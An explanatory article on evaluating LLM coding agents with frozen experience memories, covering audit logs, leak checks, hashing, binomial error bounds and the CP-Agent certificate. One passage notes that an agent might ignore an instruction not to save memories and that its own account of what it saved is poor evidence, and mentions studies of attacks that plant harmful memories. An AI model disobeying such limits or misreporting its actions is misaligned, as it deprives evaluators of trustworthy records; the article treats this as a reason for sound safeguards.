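  calculate the error bounds, allowing for every listed version
  choose one version by the rule written down in PREPARE
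  freeze it

TEST                                   write mode: AUDIT LOG ONLY
  for each problem in TEST:
      start with the snapshot and empty working notes
      attempt the problem using visible feedback only
      send any new lesson to the audit log
      record the hidden verdict where the agent cannot read it
  check that the snapshot and settings have not changed
  report the score
```

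## How is experience from the test problems recorded without being retrieved?

CP-Agent's audit log keeps the lessons from calibration and test problems. Discarding them would protect the results equally well, but developers can use the log after the run. If the agent fails a shortest-path problem, they can check whether it read the lesson about negative costs and ignored it, or predicted the wrong category and never saw the lesson. They may also want to add the new lessons to the memory after the benchmark, which is the use Wang and colleagues give for the log.

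A log also lets outsiders check results that they often can't check by rerunning the test. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of memory in software agents, publishes saved records that anyone can use to repeat its analysis exactly. New runs can give different results because the agent depends on a model that a company hosts and may change.

### The rule and the two write modes

Let Aᵢ be the audit log when the agent starts target problem i, and eᵢ a lesson from that problem. CP-Agent's rule is

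Aᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ ∪ {eᵢ}

Mᵢ₊₁ = M*

The symbol ∪ means that the program adds the lesson to the log, which grows while the memory stays the same.

This is the audit-only write mode. In deployment mode, the program instead passes the lesson to the update step from the build stage, and the next problem starts with the changed memory. The modes differ only after the agent has finished a problem, so the choice of mode doesn't affect how it works on that problem.

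Wang and colleagues require audit-only mode for every result that comes with a certificate. Anyone who reuses their software should confirm the setting, because the README has instructions for starting a trace viewer but no mention of write modes or an audit log.

Freezing some memory systems requires turning off more than one process. In *EvoDisco* (2026), the agent saves new memories after each task, and a separate process called evolution revises the memory's structure. Evolution stops after the first 80% of the learning tasks, while ordinary saving continues to the end. During tests on held-out tasks, both are off and only retrieval is on. A write mode that only blocked new entries would not freeze this memory, because evolution could still revise its structure.

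*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that play Minecraft, uses a stricter read-only mode. It turns off both memory writes and reflection, the step in which a model writes a lesson, so target tasks produce no new lessons to log. Developers who want this strict mode and a record of lessons could save the raw attempts during the test and extract the lessons afterwards.

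### Keeping the hidden judge's verdicts from the agent

In CP-Agent, the hidden judge's verdicts on calibration problems serve only as labels for programs the agent has already submitted. A program that fails the visible tests never reaches that stage, so it counts as neither a success nor a false admission.

Wang and colleagues bar hidden verdicts from prompts, routing, retrieval and memory writes on the target splits. They also bar using hidden verdicts to choose between versions of the agent. This second rule can only apply to verdicts on test problems, because they chose the winning version by its certificate, which they calculated from verdicts on calibration problems.

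The barrier is less complete on ICPC-Eval, where the agent may submit up to five programs for each problem. An agent that gets another attempt could infer that the judge rejected its last program, even without seeing the verdict. Because the memory is frozen, any benefit is limited to that problem.

Developers can keep verdicts out of lessons by limiting what the lesson-writing function accepts. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) uses a similar limit to keep future tasks out of a memory writer's input. Its function accepts only a segment of a past episode, and the prompt has a single blank, for that segment's text. If CP-Agent's lesson writer accepts only the problem, the two programs and the visible feedback, a programmer can't pass it a verdict by mistake.

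In CP-Agent's published pseudocode, the program logs hidden verdicts in the same loop that runs the agent. If the agent submits only once per problem, it would be safer to save the submissions and run the hidden judge after the agent has finished the whole split.

### Separating the log from the memory

Storing the audit log separately from the snapshot, with retrieval code that can reach only the snapshot, keeps new lessons from being retrieved or displacing old ones. It would be easier to put all the lessons in one database, mark the new ones "audit only", and filter them out of every search, but one search without the filter would expose them. Even a perfect filter might not be enough in CP-Agent, because its categories have limited space. A lesson from a test problem could push a historical one out of a full category, which would change the agent's advice even though the agent never read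 the new lesson.

An agent that runs code, such as CP-Agent, may also be able to open the log as an ordinary file unless the system blocks access. In *DreamBench-SWE*, the agent works inside a container, a closed environment with its own files. The logs, hidden answers and reference solutions are outside the container.

The snapshot should be read-only in the file system or database, so that any attempt to change it fails. Telling the agent not to save anything is weaker, because the model might not obey. The agent's own account of what it saved is also poor evidence. *MemSecBench* (2026), which studies attacks that plant harmful memories, checks for writes by comparing the stored memory before and after, rather than relying on the agent's report or even a successful call to the memory tool. In a frozen evaluation, that comparison should find no difference.

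A fingerprint makes the comparison quick. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character code, and changing one letter of the file changes the code completely. Song and colleagues provide for such fingerprints of their agents' memory files. Developers of a frozen agent could take fingerprints before calibration, before the test and after it, and all three should match.

The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects what the agent reads, including any reuse scores and the order of the lessons. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* tested 12 cases by changing only the position of one memory in the model's input, and the answer changed in 8 of them.

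Outsiders also need to know when the developers took the fingerprint. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), a study of agents that inherit memories, hashed and timestamped its experimental plans before the main runs. It entered the plans for most later experiments in a public registry before running them, but entered those for the earliest runs only afterwards, which the paper does not count as preregistration.

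### Leftover files and saved responses

An agent can carry experience from one problem to the next without using its memory. A Minecraft agent may do better on a later task because it still has an axe from an earlier one. Song and colleagues therefore reset the world and the agent's inventory before each target task, and carried over only a declared file of experience. A programming agent could benefit in the same way from a useful script left in its working directory.

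*SkillBuffBench* (2026), which measures how much packaged instructions help agents, has detailed rules for preventing runs from using experience from earlier runs when memory is off. Each run gets a new workspace and session, and shares no history, cache or memory area with other runs. Researchers collect the logs and output files but put nothing from them into later runs. They may reuse only the credentials for calling the model. Tests of an agent with a frozen memory could follow the same rules, with a copy of M* loaded at the start of each problem.

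*HEAMS* (2026), a framework for evaluating agent memory, also creates new storage for each test scenario and deletes it at the end. It keeps a log of every memory operation and the full sequence of messages and tool calls that the agent saw, and these records remain after the storage is deleted.

Researchers often cache a model's responses to avoid paying for the same request twice, and these caches are easy to overlook. In preliminary checks for *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), the researchers found that their software was reusing saved responses across repeated runs, which can make an agent look more consistent than it is.

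### Checks that would expose a leak

If developers label every lesson with the problem it came from, the problem's split and the date, they can check that every lesson the agent retrieved during the evaluation came from the historical split. In CP-Agent, retrieving a lesson from a problem dated 2025 would be proof of a leak.

In *GenMem*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar audit on a memory for several kinds of agent, comparing the sources of the initial memories with the test questions. They found no overlap for three question-answering benchmarks. For a fourth, Bamboogle, the 125 test questions had also supplied 500 of the entries used to build the memory. Matching fingerprints would not have revealed this, because the overlap was there from the start.

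Another check is to compare prompts. The general lessons in CP-Agent's instructions should be identical, character for character, on every target problem. Unlike a comparison of scores, this check isn't affected by chance.

Developers should also test the checks themselves. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* deliberately introduces a fault for each of its barriers and requires the matching check to detect it. Developers could test an audit log by adding a lesson with a nonsense phrase to it and searching every prompt for that phrase, which should not appear. They could then put the same lesson into a spare copy of the memory and confirm that the search finds it.

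Shuffling the test problems can reveal leaks that nobody thought to look for. If no experience passes between problems, changing their order should change the results only by ordinary run-to-run noise. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of noise in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* by running the model again with the same memory and test environment.

Scores can vary considerably between runs. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 47 test problems, and always gets the same result on the other 120. Its score then has a standard deviation of √(47 × 0.25), or 3.4 problems, which is about 2.1 percentage points of the 167-problem total. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so a three-point gap after shuffling would not be unusual. With five runs in each of the two orders, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls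 to 1.3 points.

A leak can still go undetected in total scores, as in the earlier example of 20 families, where the expected total is the same in any order. Developers should also compare early problems with late ones. In a random order, the agent with an updating memory would solve about 66% of the first 50 problems and 83% of the last 50. With a frozen memory, the agent's average score over many shuffles would be the same for both halves.

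Published papers support some of these safeguards more directly than others:

| Safeguard | Described in a paper | Inference from the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of log and memory | The log grows and the memory stays fixed (Wang and colleagues); logs stay outside the agent's container (*DreamBench-SWE*) | Two physical stores instead of a filter |
| Read-only memory | Writes are off during tests (*EvoDisco*, Song and colleagues) | File or database permissions that block writes |
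| Fingerprint | SHA-256 codes for memory files (Song and colleagues) | Matching codes before and after each stage |
| Source labels | An audit of sources against test questions (Jiang and colleagues) | A check of every lesson retrieved |
| Clean start | New workspace, session and cache for each run (*SkillBuffBench*) | A new copy of M* for each problem |
| Planted faults | A deliberate fault for each barrier (*What Is This Memory Useful For?*) | A nonsense lesson in the audit log |
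| Comparison across problems | None | Identical instructions, shuffled orders, early against late problems |

### Testing a copy while the original keeps learning

Researchers can follow an agent's progress by testing frozen copies of its memory while the original keeps changing. Lin and colleagues do this with agents that trade in simulated markets. Each agent has five opportunities to learn, and the researchers copy its memory before the first and after each one, which gives six checkpoints. They test the read-only copies on separate episodes and never give the results to the process that updates the original.

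Jiang and colleagues let their agent learn from a stream of questions. After each block, they pause the stream and test the agent on a fixed set of other questions, with memory writing turned off. At each pause, they also save the whole memory and a log of all operations on it. They score each answer in the stream before the memory changes, but leave the correct answer out of the prompt for the memory update.

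Developers who save both the memory and the operations could also start from one saved memory, apply the logged operations and compare the result with the next saved memory. If the two differ, something changed the memory without leaving a record. For CP-Agent's snapshot, the list of operations during calibration and testing should be empty.

### Adding the log to the memory

After the benchmark, developers can add the logged lessons to the retrievable memory. CP-Agent's calibration and test problems would then no longer be a fair test of the new memory, since it could contain a repair for a problem the agent is being tested on. The error bounds would not apply to the agent with the new memory either, because they describe the agent with M*.

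Developers could limit the loss by adding only the lessons from calibration problems. This would keep the test problems out of the memory, but they would need new problems for calibration. They should also keep a copy of M*, which contains no lessons from the target splits. They can then still use the problems in those splits to compare how different models perform with M*, although they have now seen the results and may be tempted to adjust other settings to suit them.

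CP-Agent's developers could test an enlarged memory on later batches of problems from LiveCodeBench Pro. A fixed benchmark such as WebArena gets no new tasks, so each task whose lessons are added to the memory can no longer be used for a clean test.

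## Why does freezing the memory keep the calibration bound valid?

An error bound from the calibration split has to describe a single agent. Freezing the memory keeps the agent the same throughout, so its results on separate problems behave like flips of the same coin, and the binomial distribution gives an exact bound. If the memory updates during calibration, the results come from a series of different agents, and the bound may not hold for the one that is later tested.

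### Why the results behave like coin flips

Whether an agent makes a false admission depends on the problem, the memory and chance, since the model chooses its words partly at random. In symbols,

Yᵢ = g(Xᵢ, Rᵢ, M*)

Here Xᵢ is the i-th calibration problem, Rᵢ stands for the model's random choices on it, M* is the frozen snapshot, and g is the rest of the agent. Yᵢ is 1 if the agent makes a false admission and 0 if it doesn't.

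Suppose the problems come independently from one source. The random choices are also independent from one problem to the next, and M* and g never change, so the results are independent and each has the same chance q of being 1. The value of q is unknown, but the calibration results are repeated measurements of it.

The problems don't have to be equally hard. If half the problems in the source are easy, with a 2% chance of a false admission, and half are hard, with an 18% chance, then a problem picked at random has a 10% chance. Picking the problem is part of the coin flip. Varying difficulty does no harm because a hard problem doesn't make the next one any harder. (CP-Agent's calibration and test problems come from different quarters, so they only approximate a single source.)

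*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives the classic version of this argument for a classifier, a program that sorts examples into two groups. The argument's one unverifiable assumption is that the examples are independent. It also requires the learner to commit to a classifier before seeing the test examples. For an agent with an experience memory, that commitment includes the memory snapshot.

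The bound holds even if the lessons are bad. A snapshot full of bad advice will make the agent fail more often, and those failures will show up in the calibration results. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar property in BranchCert, a method for testing programs that edit themselves. BranchCert predicts how each edit will change the score on each task, then runs the tasks in random order. Poor predictions mean that it needs more test runs, but they don't make its verdicts less reliable than promised, because it fixes the predictions before drawing the order.

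### The exact binomial bound

In 1934 the statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published a way to bound a coin's bias from the number of heads in a series of flips. Their method rules out every rate of heads that would make the observed count too unlikely.

Suppose an agent makes no false admissions on 166 calibration problems, the number in CP-Agent's calibration split. If its true rate of false admissions is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)¹⁶⁶.

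| True rate of false admissions | Chance of seeing none in 166 problems |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.5% |
| 4% | 0.11% |
| 4.48% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.0000025% |

CP-Agent's developers allow each bound of this kind an error of 0.0005, or 0.05%. Any rate above 4.48% would make a clean record less likely than that, so the method rejects it. The upper bound is

1 − 0.0005^(1/166) = 0.0448

or about 4.5%. If the agent's true rate is higher, a record this clean will turn up less than once in 2,000 calibrations.

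For k false admissions in n problems, the upper bound is the largest false-admission rate q at which the probability of k or fewer false admissions is at least 0.0005. With 166 problems, one false admission instead of none would raise the bound from 4.5% to 5.9%. A lower bound on the success rate similarly excludes rates so low that the observed number of successes would be too unlikely.

The usual standard error formula would be useless here because it gives zero when there are no false admissions, which would imply that 166  clean problems are enough to prove the agent will never fail. Langford criticises the common use of this formula and recommends the exact calculation instead. In one of the tutorial's examples, a weather forecaster is wrong on 38 days out of 100, and the exact 90% interval for the true error rate runs from 30% to 47%.

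The 0.05% allowance is very strict because it is a small share of a larger one. CP-Agent allows a 10% chance that something in the whole calibration is wrong. It sets aside a quarter of this, 2.5%, for bounds based on direct counts of successes and false admissions. There are 50 of these bounds, because the agent has five versions, each version has up to five steps, and each step needs two bounds. Each bound therefore gets 2.5% ÷ 50 = 0.05%. A developer who needed only one bound and accepted a 5% chance of error could report a bound of 1.8% from the same clean record.

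### Where the argument fails for an updating memory

With an updating memory, the formula for a result becomes

Yᵢ = g(Xᵢ, Rᵢ, Mᵢ)

where Mᵢ contains lessons from the problems before the i-th. The result now depends on earlier problems as well as the current one. The chance of a false admission can also change after every problem, so there is no single q to measure. The expression (1 − q)¹⁶⁶ came from multiplying the same number by itself 166 times, and that step is no longer allowed.

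Suppose an agent makes no false admissions on its first 160 calibration problems, then saves a bad lesson, "if the public tests pass, stop checking", and starts making false admissions on 20% of problems. There is a 26% chance that it makes none on the last six calibration problems, in which case the developers will report an upper bound of 4.5% and send an agent with a 20% rate to the test. Even if all six problems end in false admissions, the bound rises to only about 11%. The bound is therefore below the agent's new rate every time, although it should fail in at most one of 2,000 calibrations.

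The calculation gives all 166 results equal weight as evidence about the agent, but 160 of them came from an earlier version of it. A helpful lesson near the end would cause the opposite error, making the bound too pessimistic. Averaging doesn't solve the problem either, because luck that carries over between problems makes the error bars too narrow, as in the earlier example of 20 families.

A frozen memory can still invalidate the bound if the developers froze it too late. If the memory contains correct solutions to all 166 calibration problems, for example, the agent can copy them, make no false admissions and get a bound of 4.5%. The memory didn't change during calibration, but it depended on the calibration problems, so the results don't show how the agent would perform on new ones. The developers have to freeze the memory before the agent, or anyone who can edit its lessons, has learned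 anything from the calibration split.

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents that analyse an experiment while it is still running. The agent may use new observations to improve later analyses, but not to choose the analysis that evaluates those same observations. It therefore locks its statistical model before each batch of data arrives.

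The claims developers can still make depend on when the agent could write to its memory. The table assumes that all the problems come independently from one source.

| Problems on which the agent may write to memory | Is the calibration bound valid for a fixed agent? | Does the bound cover the agent being tested? | Does the test score describe one fixed agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
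| Historical and calibration | No | No | Yes |
| Historical and test | Yes, for the agent with M* | Only on the first test problem | No |
| Historical, calibration and test | No | No | No |

Developers who let the agent learn during calibration and then freeze its memory can still get a clean test score. They can also calculate a new binomial bound from the test results, since the final memory is fixed and contains nothing from the test problems. But they can't use the calibration results to guarantee anything about the test, or rely on the error bounds when they choose between versions.

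If the agent learns only during the test, the calibration bound remains correct for the agent with M*. The developers could restore M* afterwards and deploy that agent, and the bound would still apply. However, the test score would come from a series of later versions of the agent, whose memories had changed.

Even an agent that learns throughout the test produces an accurate record of how many problems it solved in that order. But bounds for such an agent need different mathematics that allows the success rate to change from one problem to the next.

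### From separate bounds to one certificate

CP-Agent can work on a problem in several steps. The attempt ends in success when the hidden judge accepts a program, and it also ends if the agent makes a false admission. If a program fails the visible checks, the problem stays active for the next step.

The certificate is a lower bound on the chance that the agent succeeds within a given number of steps, T, and before any false admission. It uses two rates for each step t:

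- qₜ is the chance of a false admission at step t on a problem that is still active.
- hₜ is the chance of a success at step t on a problem that is still active.

The developers use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate an upper bound Uₜ on qₜ and a lower bound Lₜ on hₜ from the problems that are still active. If the agent has finished 100 of the 166 problems by the end of step 1, the bounds for step 2 use the other 66. The number of active problems depends on chance, but the bounds are still valid because the method works for every possible number. The problems must be independent of one another, but the steps within a problem can be dependent, as they are when an agent repairs its own program and carries information from one step to the next.

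The derivation then takes three steps.

1. The chance of getting through all T steps without a false admission is at least (1 − U₁) × (1 − U₂) × … × (1 − U_T). This can be called the clean bound.
2. The chance that a problem is still active after T steps is at most (1 − L₁) × (1 − L₂) × … × (1 − L_T). This can be called the unfinished bound.
3. If the agent has made no false admission, it has either succeeded or left the problem active. Subtracting the unfinished problems from the clean ones leaves the successes, so the chance of success is at least the clean bound minus the unfinished bound.

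In symbols,

certificate = ∏(1 − Uₜ) − ∏(1 − Lₜ)

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all T steps. If the result is negative, the certificate is zero.

A small invented example makes the subtraction easier to follow. An agent has two steps, and on active problems it has a 50% chance of success and a 10% chance of a false admission at each. Out of 100 problems, the average results would be:

| Step | Active at the start | Successes | False admissions | Still active |
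|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The agent avoids a false admission on 86 problems and leaves 16 active, so it succeeds on 70. If the developers know the exact rates and put them into the certificate, the clean bound is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, the unfinished bound is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, and the certificate is 81% − 25% = 56%.

The certificate is correct but 14 points too low, even if the developers know the exact rates. The clean bound is lower than the true 86% because it applies the second 10% risk to problems the agent has already solved. The unfinished bound is higher than the true 16% because it ignores the problems that ended in false admissions. Real calibration adds a further loss because the developers have to use cautious bounds instead of the exact rates.

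Developers who only want the final probability could avoid much of this loss by counting the calibration problems on which the agent succeeded before any false admission, then calculating a single binomial bound from that count. The step-by-step certificate is more useful for diagnosis because it shows whether an agent submits too many wrong programs or rarely finds a right one.

CP-Agent's developers published these values for five steps on the calibration split, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat as the language model:

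| Version of the agent | Clean bound | Unfinished bound | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 63.9% | 60.3% | 3.6% |
| With the Solution Validator | 69.5% | 63.4% | 6.1% |
| With the Hypothesis Prober as well | 73.4% | 61.9% | 11.5% |
| With Test Augmentation as well | 76.5% | 60.3% | 16.2% |
| Full agent, with the frozen memory | 79.5% | 54.1% | 25.4% |

The full agent's certificate is 79.5% − 54.1% = 25.4%. Taken at face value, this means the agent has at least a 25.4% chance of succeeding on a new problem from the same source within five steps and before any false admission. This bound has 90% confidence because the total error allowance is 10%.

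Adding the memory raised the certificate by 9.2 points. Of these, 6.2 came from a lower unfinished bound, the effect the developers expected from lessons that help the agent find a solution. The other 3.0 came from a higher clean bound.

The certificate can't be compared directly with CP-Agent's score on the LiveCodeBench Pro test problems, because the certificate covers five steps and the score allows only one submission. The certificate is also stricter than the ICPC-Eval score, which counts a problem as solved even if the judge rejected an earlier program.

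### Choosing between versions on the calibration split

Picking the version with the highest certificate would normally make that version look better than it is. CP-Agent avoids this by making the bounds for all five versions strict enough to hold at the same time.

The reasoning uses the union bound, a basic rule of probability. If each of 50 bounds has at most a 0.05% chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 50 × 0.05% = 2.5%, however the errors are related. When none is wrong, the developers can pick any version for any reason, including that it has the highest certificate, and its bounds will still hold.

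*Learn then Test* (2021) turns this reasoning into a general procedure for choosing a setting, such as the cutoff for submitting an answer. The developer lists the possible settings and uses the calibration data to test each one against the hypothesis that its error rate is too high. A correction for multiple tests limits the chance of approving even one bad setting. The developer can then choose whichever approved setting is most useful.

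The same approach works for snapshots. Developers might save one after 200 historical problems, another after 300 and a third after all 387, to see whether the later lessons help. In CP-Agent, this would increase the number of versions from five to seven. There would then be 70 bounds, each with a smaller share of the 2.5%, and the upper bound after a clean record on 166 problems would rise from 4.5% to 4.7%.

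Long lists are surprisingly cheap. The upper bounds below assume no false admissions in 166 problems, five steps, and the same 2.5% allowance.

| Versions on the list | Allowed error for each bound | Upper bound on false admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 0.005% | 5.8% |
| 500 | 0.0005% | 7.1% |

The shares can be unequal. Developers who strongly expect one version to win can give it most of the allowance and get a tighter bound for it, as long as they fix the shares before looking at the results.

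Developers can't add a snapshot to the list after seeing the calibration results. Suppose the agent makes several false admissions on geometry problems, and a developer writes three geometry lessons to prevent them. Counting the new snapshot as a sixth version and giving it a sixth of the error allowance isn't enough, because different calibration problems would have led to different mistakes and different lessons. The list would have to include every snapshot the developer might have written in response to any possible result. That includes a snapshot with solutions to all 166 calibration problems, and a small adjustment to the error allowance can't make its clean record on those problems meaningful.

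The developer can still use the geometry lessons, but the new snapshot needs new calibration problems. A new prompt, retrieval rule or set of categories also requires new calibration problems.

When an agent keeps proposing changes to itself, nobody can list them all in advance. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each proposed edit a shrinking share of one error budget. Shares of 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, for example, never add up to more than 10%, no matter how many edits follow. This limits the total error, but each edit still needs a valid test. If the developer tested the geometry lessons on the problems that inspired them, the test would be invalid even with shrinking shares.

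The drawback is that later edits face increasingly strict tests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) points out that limiting the chance of any wrong acceptance across many rounds can block useful updates as well as bad ones. In its method, TRUST, a language model reads the history of earlier rounds and helps direct more of the error budget to promising candidates. CP-Agent's simpler approach of choosing among five fixed versions avoids this problem, but limits it to options the developers thought of beforehand.

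### Do the published values fit the definitions?

The certificate's derivation is sound, but two of the published values are hard to reconcile with it. The calculations below apply the CP-Agent paper's definitions to its published figures and don't come from the paper.

The language model alone is the easiest version to check. It has no visible tests to pass, so it submits its first program on every problem. The attempt ends whether the hidden judge accepts or rejects that program, so no problem can be active at step 2 or later.

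When a step has no active problems, the paper sets the upper bound on false admissions to 1 and the lower bound on success to 0. This is a sensible precaution, since an empty sample provides no evidence that an agent is safe. For the language model alone, the rule makes U₂, U₃, U₄ and U₅ all equal to 1. The clean bound then contains the factor 1 − 1 = 0, so both the bound and the certificate are zero. The published values are 63.9% and 3.6%.

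Relaxing the rule to leave out the empty steps and use step 1 alone doesn't produce the published values either. The developers could reasonably do this, because they know from the design that no problem reaches step 2. At step 1, every problem is either a success or a false admission, so the success rate is exactly 1 minus the false-admission rate. Both bounds have the same error allowance, so L₁ = 1 − U₁. The clean bound is 1 − U₁ and the unfinished bound is 1 − L₁ = U₁, so they must add up to 100%, but the published values add up to 63.9% + 60.3% = 124.2%.

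If we used step 1 alone, an unfinished bound of 60.3% would also mean that the language model solves at least 39.7% of problems on its first attempt. It solved only 25.8% of the test problems. Harder test problems could explain some of this gap, but not why the two bounds add up to more than 100%.

The published values could still come from a baseline with a different stopping rule, such as one that lets the model try again after the judge rejects its program. Such a rule would contradict the definition of the certificate, in which a false admission ends the attempt. The 63.9% figure doesn't follow from the definitions as written.

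The full agent's clean bound of 79.5% needs a more cautious reading. A bound based on counts can't go below the value for a perfect record, which is 4.48% when all 166 problems are active. If this applies at all five steps, the clean bound is

(1 − 0.0448)⁵ = 79.5%

This matches the published figure to the last digit. It is also the highest value that direct counts can give, and it requires that the agent make no false admissions at any step and that all 166 problems still be active at step 5. The second condition would mean that the agent solved no problems in the first four steps.

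When the agent solves problems early, fewer remain active. Even a perfect record on them is weaker evidence, so the highest value the clean bound can reach is lower.

| Active problems at steps 1 to 5 | Highest clean bound from direct counts |
|---|---|
| 166, 166, 166, 166, 166 | 79.5% |
| 166, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 70.5% |
| 166, 83, 83, 83, 83 | 66.2% |
| 166, 66, 54, 50, 50 | 54.6% |

The last row uses another of the paper's results on the calibration split. With the memory, the judge had accepted a program for 60.2% of the problems by the first step, 67.5% by the second and 69.9% by the third. That is 100, 112 and 116 problems, so at most 66, 54 and 50 would remain active after those steps. The ceiling of 54.6% is barely above the published unfinished bound of 54.1%, so the certificate would shrink from 25.4% to about half a percentage point.

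That comparison is only approximate, because the two results may not count steps in the same way. The acceptance figures count each program that passes the public tests as a step, whereas the certificate also requires a program to pass any generated tests before the agent can submit it. A correct program that fails a faulty generated test could therefore count as a success in the acceptance figures but leave the problem active in the certificate. With 100 successes at step 1, the unfinished bound could be no higher than about 53%, slightly below the published 54.1%, which is a small sign that the counts differ.

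CP-Agent has a second way to bound false admissions. It multiplies a bound on how often the agent writes a wrong program that gets past the Hypothesis Prober by a bound on how often such a program then passes the generated tests. At each step, the developers use the lower of this product and the bound from direct counts. They put the bound on passing the generated tests at about 37%, so the product can be much lower than the bound from direct counts.

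This could justify the 79.5% bound. With 166, 66, 54, 50 and 50 active problems, and with 37% at every step, the clean bound could reach 82% if no wrong program got past the Hypothesis Prober. To keep the bound at 79.5%, the agent could let through at most nine wrong programs at step 1 and none afterwards. That is possible, but it would be impressive for an agent that failed to get a program accepted at the first step on 66 of its 166 problems.

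The 79.5% is therefore reachable in principle, but not from direct counts once the agent has started solving problems. It exactly matches five perfect steps of 166 problems, which suggests that the calculation may have used all 166 at every step, including those already finished. The match could also be a coincidence.

The case for freezing the memory depends only on the coin-flip argument, so neither calculation affects it. The calculations also leave CP-Agent's test scores unchanged, because those are simple counts of accepted programs. But they do cast doubt on the size of the published certificates, and possibly on their ranking, which the developers used to choose the full agent. With the numbers of active problems, successes and false admissions at each step for each of the five versions, readers could recalculate every certificate and check both the sizes and the ranking.

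## What have experiments with frozen and updating memories found?

Experiments have found that a frozen memory can greatly improve an agent's results on new problems, but it often helps only a little and sometimes makes them worse. With an updating memory, the score also depends on the order of the tasks and on luck early in the run. The effect of freezing itself is harder to determine, because that requires testing the same agent on the same problems with both a frozen and an updating memory.

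### What the memory added to CP-Agent

Wang and colleagues published test scores for all five versions of CP-Agent, again using DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat as the language model. The last two versions differ only in the frozen memory.

| Version | LiveCodeBench Pro test split (one submission) | ICPC-Eval (up to five submissions) | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 25.8% | 22.9% | $0.002 |
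| With the Solution Validator | 43.7% | 31.4% | $0.023 |
| With the Hypothesis Prober as well | 44.3% | 32.2% | $0.027 |
| With Test Augmentation as well | 46.1% | 33.1% | $0.043 |
| Full agent, with the frozen memory | 48.5% | 33.9% | $0.035 |

The memory raised the number of problems solved from 77 to 81 on the 167 test problems and from 39 to 40 on the 118 ICPC-Eval problems. Most of CP-Agent's improvement came from running programs on the public tests, and the Solution Validator alone added 30 solved test problems.

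Solving four more problems is weak evidence that the memory helps. Both versions attempted the same 167 problems, so only the problems that one version solved and the other missed can reveal a difference. In the best case for the memory, there were four such problems, and the version with memory solved them all. If the memory had no effect, a split that one-sided, in either direction, would still occur 12.5% of the time (2 × 0.5⁴). If the version with memory solved ten problems that the other missed, and missed six that the other solved, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 45% of the time.

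The effect is larger on the calibration split. The table gives the number of problems for which the hidden judge had accepted a program by each step. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a step is a program that passes the public tests, and on ICPC-Eval it is an official submission.

| Problems and version | By step 1 | By step 2 | By step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 calibration problems, no memory | 84 (50.6%) | 102 (61.4%) | 114 (68.7%) |
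| 166 calibration problems, frozen memory | 100 (60.2%) | 112 (67.5%) | 116 (69.9%) |
| 118 ICPC-Eval problems, no memory | 22 (18.6%) | 26 (22.0%) | 32 (27.1%) |
| 118 ICPC-Eval problems, frozen memory | 26 (22.0%) | 30 (25.4%) | 34 (28.8%) |

On the calibration problems, the advantage from memory shrank from 16 problems at the first step to two at the third (from 9.6 percentage points to 1.2). On ICPC-Eval, it shrank from four problems to one by the fifth submission. The lessons seem mainly to help the agent solve problems sooner, and less often to help it solve problems it would otherwise never solve. Consistent with this, adding the memory cut the average cost per problem from 4.3 cents to 3.5, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a reduction in fruitless trial and error.

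It is unclear why the memory added 9.6 points at the first calibration step but only 2.4 on the test split. Attempts were counted differently in the two cases, since an answer on the test split also had to pass any generated tests. The developers chose the full agent for its calibration results, so selection may have inflated its lead there. The test problems are a few months further from the historical ones, so the lessons may apply less well to them. Chance could also explain much of the gap.

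None of the five versions had an updating memory, so the comparison can't measure the leakage that freezing prevented. Measuring it would require a sixth version that kept learning during the test.

### Larger gains on similar tasks

A frozen memory can help much more when new tasks closely resemble the old ones. *EvoDisco* tested this with a memory that stores experience as a network of notes. A small trained program decides when to merge related notes, split broad ones, link separate ones or rearrange a chain of notes. After one pass through the training tasks, the agent attempted held-out tasks with the memory frozen.

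The experiments tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on four benchmarks. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. WebShop is a simulated online shop. The other two, from LifelongAgentBench, involve administering a computer and querying a database. For comparison, the same model ran without a memory and with several earlier memory designs, including MemP, which turns past attempts into reusable procedures.

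| Benchmark | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | No memory | MemP, frozen | EvoDisco, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 3,553 | 140 | 52.9% | 75.7% | 88.6% |
| WebShop | 500 | 200 | 32.5% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| Computer administration | 350 | 150 | 72.7% | 76.0% | 77.3% |
| Database | 361 | 139 | 84.9% | 73.4% | 87.1% |

On ALFWorld, the agent completed 124 of the 140 held-out tasks with EvoDisco's memory and 74 without a memory, a gain far too large to be chance. ALFWorld has only six types of chore, so its thousands of training tasks include many examples of each, and the held-out tasks come from the same distribution. On the other three benchmarks the gain was three to seven tasks, and the paper cautions against treating its smallest margins as statistically significant.

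A frozen memory can also hurt performance. Freezing stops the agent from adding new lessons during evaluation, but it doesn't remove bad ones already stored. On the database tasks, MemP solved 16 fewer problems than the same model with no memory, and two other designs did about as badly.

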